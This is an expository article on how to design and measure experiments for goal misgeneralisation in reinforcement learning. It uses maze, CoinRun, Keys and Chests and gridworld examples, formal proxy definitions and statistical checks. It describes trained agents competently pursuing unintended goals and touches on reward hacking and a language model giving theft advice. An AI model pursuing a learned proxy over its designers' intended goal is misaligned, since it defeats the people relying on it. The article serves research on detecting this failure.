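# Testing for goal misgeneralisation with perfect and imperfect reward proxies

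## Rewards, proxies and goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a system trained on a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers never intended. Researchers study it mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. To test for it, they design the training so that pursuing some other goal, called a *proxy*, earns much the same reward as pursuing the intended one. Then they change the situation so that the two goals require different actions, and observe which one the program pursues. Some proxies agree with the reward in every training situation and others only in most of them, and how to interpret a result depends a good deal on which kind they used.

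### A mouse in a maze

A mouse is in a maze of eight by eight cells that contains a piece of cheese. The mouse is the *agent*, the program that chooses actions, and the maze is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible move, given what the agent observes. A neural network usually computes these probabilities. After each move the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. Here the reward is +1 for the move that reaches the cheese and −0.1 for every other move. These values come from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trains agents in mazes of the same size, with coloured shapes in place of cheese. One attempt is an *episode*, which ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 200 moves.

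The *return* is the total reward of an episode. A mouse that gets to the cheese in six moves collects five penalties of 0.1 and then a reward of 1, so its return is 0.5. A mouse that never gets there has a return of −20. Many experiments also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1, so that early success counts for more. *Regret* is the return of the best possible policy minus the agent's return. If six moves is the shortest route, a mouse that takes eleven has a return of 0 and a regret of 0.5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard training algorithm in this field, adjusts the network a little at a time to make moves that turned out better than expected more probable.

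A *level* is one generated instance of the environment, here a layout of walls with a starting cell and a place for the cheese. The *training distribution* determines which levels appear in training and how often. Suppose the generator draws new walls for every level but always puts the cheese in the top right corner. After training, the designer changes the generator so that the cheese can be anywhere. This change in the mix of levels is a *distribution shift*. The reward stays the same, with cheese still worth 1.

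The mouse may now run to the cheese wherever it is, as the designer wanted. It may instead wander because it only memorised a few routes, which is a *capability failure*. Or it may take the shortest path through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner, which is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) scripted these cases in a 20-by-20 grid to show how they differ. Their incapable policy can follow only one path, from one start to one goal. From anywhere else, it moves at random for up to 50 steps unless it reaches that path. In the cheese maze, the wandering mouse and the corner-seeking mouse can both finish with a return of −20, so the return alone does not distinguish them.

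An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it learns to follow an expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. If the researchers flip the agent's view vertically, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent avoids obstacles as skilfully as before but keeps following the bot and accumulating penalties, even though it can observe them. An agent that idled or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*,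 had already argued that robustness needs two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal, and that for some systems people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competence at the wrong thing.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward R is placed in an altered environment and earns low reward there "because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call R the intended objective and the other reward the behavioural objective. The word "appears" limits the definition to what the agent does, so it does not depend on whether the network contains anything like a goal. To make "capably" precise, they ask whether a model of goal-seeking agents explains the agent's path better than a model of fixed reflexes does.

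The definition by Shah and colleagues applies to any learning system. In the test setting, the system's behaviour must fail at the intended goal and succeed at some other goal. The definition adds that the system must be *capable* of the intended goal, meaning that someone could tune it to do the task well quickly compared with training it from scratch. For a language model, the tuning might be no more than a better prompt. They offer this as a provisional account.

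The clause stops an experimenter from concluding that the mouse prefers the corner when it may only be unable to recognise cheese. Because the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse's network may never have learned to tell cheese from bare floor. If the cheese is then moved, the mouse still runs to the corner. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this already counts as goal misgeneralisation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it depends on how much further training with scattered cheese the mouse needs before it goes after the cheese. If it needs only a little, it already had the ability and was pursuing the wrong goal. If it needs nearly as much as a new network would, they would call it a capability failure.

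It also requires more evidence. Watching the mouse run to the corner shows that it can navigate, but not that it could have gone for the cheese. Shah and colleagues themselves chose their examples by a looser standard, requiring only that the system visibly keep some clear capabilities. For the sphere agent, they list traversing the environment and imitating another agent. But once its partner misleads it, achieving the intended goal requires exploring until it finds the right order, which neither capability covers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) leaves the extra clause out of its formal definition. Under that definition, the agent must be optimal for the training objective throughout the training distributions, then optimal for some other objective in the new ones while doing very badly on the original. Real networks meet these optimality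 conditions only approximately.

Capability failures are hard to distinguish from failures of objective because any behaviour is optimal for some goal. A mouse stuck against a wall, for example, perfectly pursues the goal "stay at this wall". Commenters on the post *2-D Robustness* asked whether any capability failure could equally be described as a failure of objective. One of them conceded that there is no principled way to divide behaviour into abilities and preferences without further assumptions, but pointed out that people do have further information, for example from fine-tuning the system and seeing what changes. Shah and colleagues rule out goals like "stay at this wall" by requiring that the other goal be a non-trivial task which the system performs nearly as well as possible. The distinction remains unclear for complicated systems, and maze experiments mostly avoid the problem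 by making both candidate goals simple enough to see.

"Low reward" is also imprecise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define it and that Shah and colleagues set no reference value, though Shah and colleagues show a random policy for comparison in two of their examples. A mouse that visits the corner before going to the cheese, taking sixteen moves where six would do, gets a return of −0.5, while a mouse that stays in the corner gets −20. It is unclear whether both returns count as low. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measure regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return achieved, which is 1 for the first mouse and 20.5 for the second. But regret does not show where poor performance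 becomes harmful, a criticism Marklund and colleagues make of regret in general.

### When the reward itself is wrong

In goal misgeneralisation the reward matches what the designer wants, whereas in *reward misspecification* it does not. Suppose the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the top right corner, because the cheese was always there. A mouse that later ran to that corner when it was empty would get the maximum score. With the reward on the cheese, the same run scores −20. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish the two by score, since unwanted behaviour under a misspecified reward still scores highly on that reward, whereas a misgeneralising agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in reward misspecification and underspecified in goal misgeneralisation, where more than one goal fits the feedback.

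We can test for goal misgeneralisation by applying the training reward to the new situation and reading off the score. This is easy when the reward is a line of code in a maze program, but much harder when it comes from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to give informative answers from innocuous questions, where informative answers are also harmless. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault was in the feedback. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the ratings on such questions were quite noisy. Shah and colleagues call the case a "possible example" of goal misgeneralisation.

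The distinction is older than the name "goal misgeneralisation". Mikulik credits Paul Christiano with an earlier split between "benign" and "malign" failures. In 2019 several people posted proposals for experiments on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, suggested training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where they differ. Langosco and colleagues took the idea for one of their mazes from Hubinger and for another game from Matthew Barnett. The first demonstrations came out in 2021, among them an agent in the platform game CoinRun that ran past a moved coin to the end of the level. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called them "objective robustness failures". Rohin Shah proposed the name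 "goal misgeneralisation", and the 2022 version of the work adopted it, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. That October, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explained the idea to general readers in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* and invited people to add examples to a public spreadsheet.

### When it can happen

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves, and a distribution shift causes a capability failure. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. This second condition follows from the agent's success in training, because it could only have earned reward there if whatever it was pursuing correlated with the reward.

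Diversity in wall layouts is easy to confuse with diversity in cheese positions. Training on ten thousand wall layouts will teach a mouse to navigate, but if the cheese is always in the same corner, the mouse can't learn whether the goal is the cheese or the corner. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two goals.

The conditions are weak, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But the conditions do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method can produce a misgeneralising agent if it can produce any agent that is optimal in training and the training situations fit two sharply different objectives equally well. This result also does not show that the agent will misgeneralise.

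Which goal an agent learns depends largely on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to reach some solutions sooner than others, and on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts from. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn instead of the intended goal to be easier to learn, either because they rely on simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

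Brown and Young provide evidence that earlier training matters too. They put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested each in over 250 mazes containing pairs of objects. The agents' choices followed shape more than colour. Agents trained on one goal object and then another kept some preference for the features of the earlier object. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. Neither of the two conditions specifies the order of training, so an experimenter can satisfy both and still end up with a mouse that goes for the cheese.

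### Perfect and imperfect proxies

A *perfect proxy* is a goal whose pursuit earns full reward in every training situation. "Go to the top right corner" is a perfect proxy for "go to the cheese" if the cheese is always in that corner during training. Pursuing either goal then earns the same reward, however long training lasts. Friedl and colleagues use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a closely related situation, in which two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training.

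An *imperfect proxy* agrees with the reward in most but not all of training. If the generator puts the cheese elsewhere in one level out of fifty, the corner is an imperfect proxy, because going there in that level doesn't get the mouse the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally classify levels by whether pursuing the proxy can reduce true reward. They call levels where it can *distinguishing* levels, and mainly study training in which these exist but are rare. Another example is Keys and Chests, a maze game in which keys are useful only for opening the chests that earn reward.

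The effect of the exceptions depends on how much reward the mouse loses in each one, as well as on how many there are. If the shortest route in every level is six moves and the mouse always runs to the corner and stays there, it gets 0.5 in 98% of levels and −20 in the other 2%. Its average is 0.09, compared with 0.5 for an ideal mouse, because the penalty for 200 moves without cheese is so large. If there is instead no penalty for moving and the cheese is worth 1, the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.98 out of a possible 1, so it has very little reward to gain by changing its behaviour. The proxy and the share of exceptions are the same in both set-ups, but it is far more surprising in the first if the mouse still runs to the corner at the end of training. With a perfect proxy, the same behaviour would not mean that the mouse had ignored evidence from the reward, because the reward would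 never have distinguished the corner from the cheese.

The word "proxy" has two uses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "proxy goal" for a goal that an agent may come to pursue even though its reward is correct. In the literature on *reward hacking*, as Marklund and colleagues summarise it, the proxy is the reward itself, a flawed stand-in for what people want that the designers told the agent to optimise. Similarly, a box in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "imperfect proxy" for a goal that a developer or user gives to a model and that falls short of the intended one. That is reward misspecification, and the same box treats goal misgeneralisation as a separate route to misalignment. From here on, "proxy" means a goal that an agent can learn under a correct reward, except where the text explicitly discusses a flawed training reward.

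## Specifying the two goals and the change from training to test

An experimenter who looks for a proxy only after training will usually find one, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. It is safer to write down before training which two goals are competing, in which levels they require different actions, and how common those levels are in training and in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a notation for this that is simple enough to work through with the mouse and cheese example.

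### Levels and goals

Let Θ be the set of all levels the generator can produce, and θ one of them. A level does not include a reward, so the experimenter can score the same maze in two ways. The *true goal* R gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese. The *proxy goal* R̃ gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse steps into the corner. The experimenter does not train the mouse on R̃, but uses it to predict what a corner-seeking mouse would do and later to check whether the trained mouse does it.

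A policy π therefore has two returns in each level, V^R(π; θ) for the cheese and V^R̃(π; θ) for the corner. This version of the maze has no penalty for moving, but later rewards count for less, so cheese that the mouse reaches on move *d* is worth γ^(*d*−1). With γ = 0.999, the value Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, cheese ten moves away is worth 0.991. All returns lie between 0 and 1, which matters for the theorem below.

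A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R̃ in that level is also optimal for R. Training in such a level therefore never penalises a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Both definitions depend only on whether pursuing the corner means getting less cheese, so a level can be non-distinguishing even if a mouse can get the cheese without reaching the corner.

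In the cheese maze this gives five cases, some of them less obvious than others.

| Where the cheese is | What the mouse can reach | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | The corner | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to the corner is the shortest path to the cheese |
| In the corner | Neither | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns 0 under both goals |
| Elsewhere | Both | Distinguishing | A mouse can run to the corner and stay there |
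| Elsewhere | Only the cheese | Distinguishing | Every policy is equally good for the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese |
| Elsewhere | Not the cheese | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns 0 true reward, so none is worse than another |

The fourth case shows why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". If walls cut off the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has no reason to do anything in particular and may reach the cheese by accident. The proxy also doesn't determine whether the mouse reaches the cheese in the third case, because R̃ gives reward only once. After visiting the corner, the mouse can stay there or go on to the cheese, and both are optimal for the proxy. Suppose the cheese is ten moves away directly and thirty by way of the corner. The mouse loses 0.99 of true return if it stays in the corner and about 0.02 if it goes on to the cheese.

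One remedy is to end the episode when the agent reaches the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this in a second maze, Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is a dish that sits under the cheese in most of training. A mouse that goes to an empty dish ends the episode, so it can't get the cheese afterwards.

If C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. A larger C leaves out levels where pursuing the proxy loses only a little reward. This hardly matters in the cheese maze, since a mouse that stays in the corner gives up more than 0.9 whenever the cheese is within 106 moves. It matters more in games where pursuing the proxy only delays the reward. The experimenter still has to justify the value of C, but choosing it in advance prevents them from picking one to suit the result. It also partly answers the complaint by Marklund and colleagues that the original definition of goal misgeneralisation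 never fixed what counts as low reward.

### The change in the mix of levels

The shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment (here, the test). All other levels are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in α close to 0, where the risk of misgeneralisation is greatest, and β close to 1, where it does the most harm. A test with a low β can hide misgeneralisation. If only one test level in ten is distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner still averages about 0.9.

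The proxy is perfect when α = 0, as in the original CoinRun and corner-cheese experiments by Langosco and colleagues, where the coin was always at the end of the level and the cheese always in the corner during training. A small positive α makes the proxy imperfect.

The value of α depends on how the experimenter words the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. If the region is two by two open cells and the proxy is "go to the corner cell", the cheese is somewhere else in three levels out of four, so α is about 0.75. But a mouse whose goal is to go to the cheese when the cheese is inside the region, and to the corner otherwise, always reaches the cheese in training, so α for that goal is 0. If an experimenter reports α = 0.75 and finds that the mouse ignores distant cheese, this does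 not show that the mouse disregarded plentiful evidence. The distinguishing levels in training must resemble those in the test, and α and β alone do not guarantee that they do.

Some proxies are imperfect within a level because they are useful only as a means to the reward. In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses up one key for each chest it opens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the proxy as a reward for both keys and chests. Their usual training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse needs every key anyway. A mouse that values keys for themselves collects them a little too early but still goes on to the chests. In the usual test level, which has 10 keys and 3 chests, the same mouse makes long detours for keys it will never use.

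These classes are only approximate. In some test levels all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, so collecting them loses no reward. Delay also matters little when γ is 0.999, since opening a chest 50 moves late reduces its value by only about 5%. Pursuing the proxy loses a lot of reward mainly when the mouse runs out of time, which happens after 128 steps in this game.

Other proxies are useful only part of the time. In Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both monster and shield. Shields are worth collecting while monsters remain, and some almost always remain during the first 25 steps. Shah and colleagues train an agent on episodes of 25 steps and test it on episodes of 200. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroys all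 the monsters and then has no further use for shields. We can fit this into the notation by treating episode length as part of the level. But α is then a poor summary, because short episodes also contain some evidence against the proxy. In them, the agent gets reward for eating apples but never for picking up a shield.

The notation fits worst when the agent causes the shift itself. In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. While the agent is unskilled, chopping faster always increases its reward. Once it is skilled, it usually clears the whole forest and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop less. No designer changes the mix from α to β, so an experimenter would have to measure both from the agent's history.

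### How a proxy can survive training

Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it returns a policy whose average true return on the training levels is within an error ε of the best. In Theorem 1, they prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of the policies that training might return is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

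The proof builds this policy level by level. In a non-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy optimally, which by definition also earns the full true return. In a distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than C. It can behave differently in the two kinds of level because the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole level. No policy can lose more than 1 in any level, and this one loses only in a share α of training levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

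The corner-seeking mouse averages 0.98 out of a possible 1, because 2% of its training levels are distinguishing and there is no penalty for moving. If training can stop anywhere within 0.03 of the optimum, it can produce this mouse. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the mouse scores 0.

When ε is 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse no longer qualifies, because it loses 0.02. But a mouse that ignores the cheese in only half of the distinguishing levels, perhaps those where the cheese is far from the corner, loses 0.01 and still qualifies. If the deployed levels are of the same kinds as the distinguishing levels, this mouse will fail in half of them. An α somewhat larger than ε therefore rules out a mouse that always follows the proxy, but not one that follows it often.

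The error ε is a fraction of the range of possible returns, so the same ε can represent different amounts of return in different games. In the earlier maze, where each move reduces the return by 0.1, returns run from −20 to 1, so an ε of 0.03 is 0.63 in the original units. This is enough to admit a mouse that takes twelve moves to reach cheese six moves away in every level, since it loses only 0.6. If the experimenter's mice are more efficient, ε is smaller, and 2% of exceptions may be enough to exclude the corner-seeker. More training should also reduce ε, which is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret their longer runs.

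### Possible and likely

Theorem 1 shows that a proxy-pursuing policy can be nearly optimal, but it doesn't give the probability that training will find that policy. By the same reasoning, a mouse that avoids the cheese whenever it starts in the bottom left cell is also nearly optimal, provided such levels are rare enough, yet few people would expect training to produce one. The corner is a more plausible proxy because a network may learn it easily, but this depends on the network and the training algorithm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave such inductive bias out of the theorem.

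The Cheese on a Dish experiment builds in a bias towards the dish. The mouse observes the maze as a stack of grids. One grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish, which makes the dish easier to learn. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy even when distinguishing levels were rare, and extra grids made it much more susceptible. R and R̃ are the same in all these versions. Brown and Young found a similar bias in agents trained on coloured shapes. A cross influenced the agents' later choices more than any other feature, and the colour black influenced them least.

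A related result for perfect proxies, by Friedl and colleagues, assumes goal-environment ambiguity, in which two objectives, U and Ũ, have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training. This is stricter than saying that every training level is non-distinguishing, which requires only that the policies optimal for the proxy also be optimal for the reward. For example, if one training level has its cheese walled off but its corner open, every policy there is optimal for the cheese, but only some are optimal for the corner. The environment is then no longer ambiguous in the strict sense, although the policies optimal for the corner are still optimal for the reward.

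They also say that the second objective *substantially diverges* from the first if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U, though they set no figure for "very badly". This is harder to satisfy than C-distinguishing, which requires only one bad policy. "Step into the corner once" fails the condition if a detour through the corner lowers the return on U only slightly, since a mouse can do that and still collect the cheese. "Go to the dish" satisfies it when the dish ends the episode, on levels where the mouse can reach the dish without crossing the cheese.

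The lemma mentioned earlier says that, given ambiguity and substantial divergence, training that may produce any optimal agent may also produce a misgeneralising one. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere and is also optimal for U throughout training. This argument does not involve ε, so it would hold even for flawless training, whereas Theorem 1 explains how a few exceptions can be ignored when training is imperfect.

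In their appendix, Friedl and colleagues explain that this "may" means possible as far as the developers know. So the lemma describes developers who cannot rule out the bad agent, and it would not apply to developers who knew that their algorithm favoured cheese. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their own framework, which shows that both outcomes can occur but does not predict which one will. Estimating how often each occurs takes experiments, which are informative only if the levels match the design.

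### A checklist before training

1. Write both goals as reward functions, and score the test levels with each. Decide what the proxy pays after the agent first reaches it, and whether the episode ends there. List rival proxies too. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun agent's behaviour might have meant "move right" or "go to the tall wall", and they needed further experiments to separate the two. If α is above 0, check that the reward is correct in the rare levels, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is and warn that in practice it may not be.

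2. Choose α, β and C in advance, and decide how low a return will count as failure.

3. Solve the levels instead of trusting the generator. In the cheese maze a shortest-path algorithm gives the best possible return and shows which levels have no solution. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed walls at random on a quarter of the cells, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner and about 7% of levels with it placed at random. A nominal α of 2% is then really below 1.9%, and even a perfect mouse cannot average much more than 0.93 in the test. Keys and Chests takes more work, because the solver has to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

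4. Keep the demands on skill the same in training and test. Moving the cheese while keeping the size of the maze and the density of walls is a clean change. Swapping 3 keys and 10 chests for 10 keys and 3 chests is less clean, because it also changes the planning problem. Agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained only on levels with many keys did worse on levels with few, and a drop like that could pass for a change of goal.

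5. Make sure that the agent can achieve the intended goal in the test. Langosco and colleagues placed their test coins only where the agent could get to them. The agent must also be able to perceive the goal, so the cheese should look the same as in training and stay visible when it is away from the corner. A useful control is to train a second agent, with the same network, entirely on distinguishing levels. If it fails as well, the test may simply be too hard. If it succeeds, the network can learn the task, but the first agent may still lack the skill. Settling that takes the further training implied by the definition of Shah and colleagues.

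## Measuring whether behaviour follows the reward

After training, an experimenter usually looks first at the agent's average return on the test levels. A high return needs little explanation, but a low one has many possible causes. Two hypothetical agents in CoinRun, a platform game, can serve as an example. In every training level, the coin is at the far end. In each test level, it is at a random location, and collecting it earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

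| Invented agent | Takes the coin | Reaches the end without the coin | Dies or gets stuck | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 40% | 57% | 3% | 4.0 |
| Stumbler | 40% | 4% | 56% | 4.0 |

The runner still plays well and runs past most of the coins, as an agent with the goal "get to the end" would. The stumbler often fails to finish a level. A third agent might average 4.0 because 60% of the coins were on ledges that no player could reach. All three have the same return, so a low return alone is no evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

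### Scores under the true goal and the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use three measures to score each trained agent. The first is the average true return over a batch of 256 distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward. This measure detects lost reward but not its cause, and unsolvable levels lower it for every agent.

An average also doesn't show where the agent fails. A mouse that averages 0.8 might miss the cheese a fifth of the time everywhere, or always miss it in one part of the maze. To distinguish these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 levels with the same walls and starting cell but the cheese in a different place in each, then coloured each position on a map of the maze by the return the mouse earned when the cheese was there. Mice that had seen more distinguishing levels in training generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still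 missed it in certain places. These maps show only one of the eight networks trained under each condition.

The second score is the proxy return, which is the return the same run would earn if the proxy were the reward. If the true return falls while the proxy return stays high, the agent is still skilled enough in the test levels to reach the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this pattern when distinguishing levels were rare in training. But both scores can be high in the corner maze, where a mouse that visits the corner on its way to the cheese gets nearly full marks on each. Cheese on a Dish mostly avoids this because the episode ends when the mouse reaches the dish.

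Keys and Chests has no obvious proxy return, so the reported measure is the average number of keys the mouse is carrying. The test levels have only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably put too much effort into collecting them. However, the mouse picks up every key it walks over. With ten keys in a small maze, even an efficient route between the chests may collect several spares, so the count should be compared with that of an agent whose only goal is to open chests.

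The third score, true return on non-distinguishing levels, measures whether the mouse learned its task. It was high in both cheese mazes for every training method and every mix of levels, so the low test returns did not come from mice that had failed to learn. The check is weak, though, because non-distinguishing levels in the corner maze only require the mouse to reach the corner. A mouse that could navigate only to the corner would do well on both these levels and the proxy return, so neither score measures whether it could reach cheese in the middle of the maze.

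### Regret

Regret corrects for unsolvable levels, because the best possible return there is zero and the agent loses nothing by failing. If the agent observes the whole level, its average regret is the gap between its average return and the best possible average. This no longer holds if the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the mouse's starting position but have the cheese on opposite sides. No mouse can take the shortest route in both, so even the best mouse has some regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this *irreducible regret*, and an experimenter should subtract it before attributing the remaining regret to the agent's goal.

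Calculating regret also requires the best possible return. Without a program that solves the level, one can substitute the highest return the agent has ever achieved there, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do in some of their training methods. This substitute fails in the levels that matter most here, those the agent has never solved. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in a level, its highest and current returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 even though its true regret may be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had trouble with this estimate in Keys and Chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in levels with few chests.

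Even exact regret does not identify the agent's goal. In a maze without move penalties, a mouse that sits in the corner and a mouse stuck against a wall both have a regret of nearly 1 when the cheese is within easy reach.

### Counting outcomes

Counting what happened in each episode distinguishes these cases. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues count a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and goal misgeneralisation when it reaches the end without the coin. They measure capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralisation on levels with randomly placed coins, so the two percentages describe different episodes. If an agent played well on familiar levels but often died on the new ones, their count of capability failures would not include those deaths. It is safer to record all the outcomes on the test levels,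 as in the table above, and to check skill on familiar levels separately.

Brown and Young also count failures. They run 100 episodes for every pair of objects and record which object the agent reaches first, or that it reaches neither within 200 steps. They then condense the results into preference scores. The "neither" count matters because a mouse might reach a cross first in ten episodes, a ring first in five, and neither in the other 85. Without those 85 episodes, the mouse would appear to prefer crosses two to one, even though it usually reaches neither object.

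Counts can overstate how often the agent pursues the coin. Touching the coin ends the episode whether the agent went for it or ran into it by chance, so some of the runner's 40% may be accidents.

### Reference points

To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculate how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level hit the test coins more often than this baseline predicts. These agents may therefore have been slightly attracted to coins, although they mostly ran past them.

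One way to estimate the accident rate is to hide the coin from the agent and count how often the agent's path crosses the coin's location. But an agent that has seen a coin in every training level may behave oddly without one. Another way is to leave the visible coin at the end of the level, as in training, and count how often the path crosses a randomly chosen spot. Both methods should use paths from the agent being tested, because an agent that dies early will run into fewer coins by accident than one that reaches the end, and using the second agent's accident rate for the first would give too high an estimate.

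For the same reason, a random agent is a poor baseline for how often an agent collects coins by accident. It rarely gets far into a level, while a competent agent that ignores coins crosses the whole level. A random agent is a better baseline for indifference. In Monster Gridworld, shields are useless once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields after that point at about the same rate as a random agent. They also used the random policy as the approximate zero point of their measure of how strongly an agent in Tree Gridworld is drawn to trees.

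An agent trained entirely on distinguishing levels can provide an upper reference point for performance as well as a control for difficulty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such agents to show the highest return one can expect. Shah and colleagues compare their agent trained on 25-step episodes with one trained on the full 200 steps. In the long test, the agent trained on shorter episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the other. A comparison agent's performance depends on its network and amount of training, so it may fall short of the best possible. If the comparison agent is undertrained, the agent under test will look better than it is.

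Matthew Barnett, who proposed the Keys and Chests game in 2019, suggested comparing the trained agent with two hard-coded agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens as many chests as possible. If the trained agent behaves more like the key collector, it has probably learned the proxy. He left the comparison qualitative, but an experimenter could make it numerical by working out, at each step, what each hard-coded agent would do from the trained agent's position. Only the steps where the two would move differently help distinguish a key collector from a chest opener.

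### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests the invented runner on 1,000 levels and it takes the coin in 40% of them. On separate sets of 1,000 levels each, a coin-blind version takes the coin in 35% and an agent trained with randomly placed coins takes it in 93%. These figures are also invented.

The runner's excess over accident is 40 − 35 = 5 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

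√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points. The coin probably has some effect on the runner, but it could be very small.

The well-trained agent beats the accident rate by 93 − 35 = 58 points and the runner beats it by 40 − 35 = 5, so the runner has achieved 5/58 of the possible gain, or about 9%. Allowing for sampling error in all three rates, the interval for this share is roughly 2% to 16%. A reader who saw only the 40% might think the runner went for the coin nearly half the time.

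The experimenter can reduce the standard error by running both agents on the same levels. If the runner takes 90 coins that the coin-blind version misses, and the coin-blind version takes 40 that the runner misses, the excess is still 50 coins in 1,000. But the standard error falls to about 1.1 percentage points, because the many levels in which both agents do the same thing no longer add noise.

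Networks trained in the same way can turn out differently, and testing on more levels does not reduce this source of error. If five runners trained from different random starts take the coin in 33%, 36%, 40%, 44% and 47% of levels, and the accident rate is 35% for each, the average excess is again 5 points. But the standard error across the networks is now about 2.5 points, and with so few networks the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 12 points. The experimenter may be fairly sure that one runner responds to coins and still not know whether this training method usually produces such runners.

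The 9% can also come from different behaviours. The runner might have a weak tendency to move towards every coin, or it might always go for coins within two squares of its path and ignore the rest. Plotting the excess against the coin's distance from the usual route would help distinguish the two.

### Agents and devices

So far the experimenter has had to decide which proxy to look for. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition is more general, and depends on whether the agent's path looks like the pursuit of any goal on a list. They assess this with a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed in *Agents and Devices* for deciding when it is useful to describe a system as having goals.

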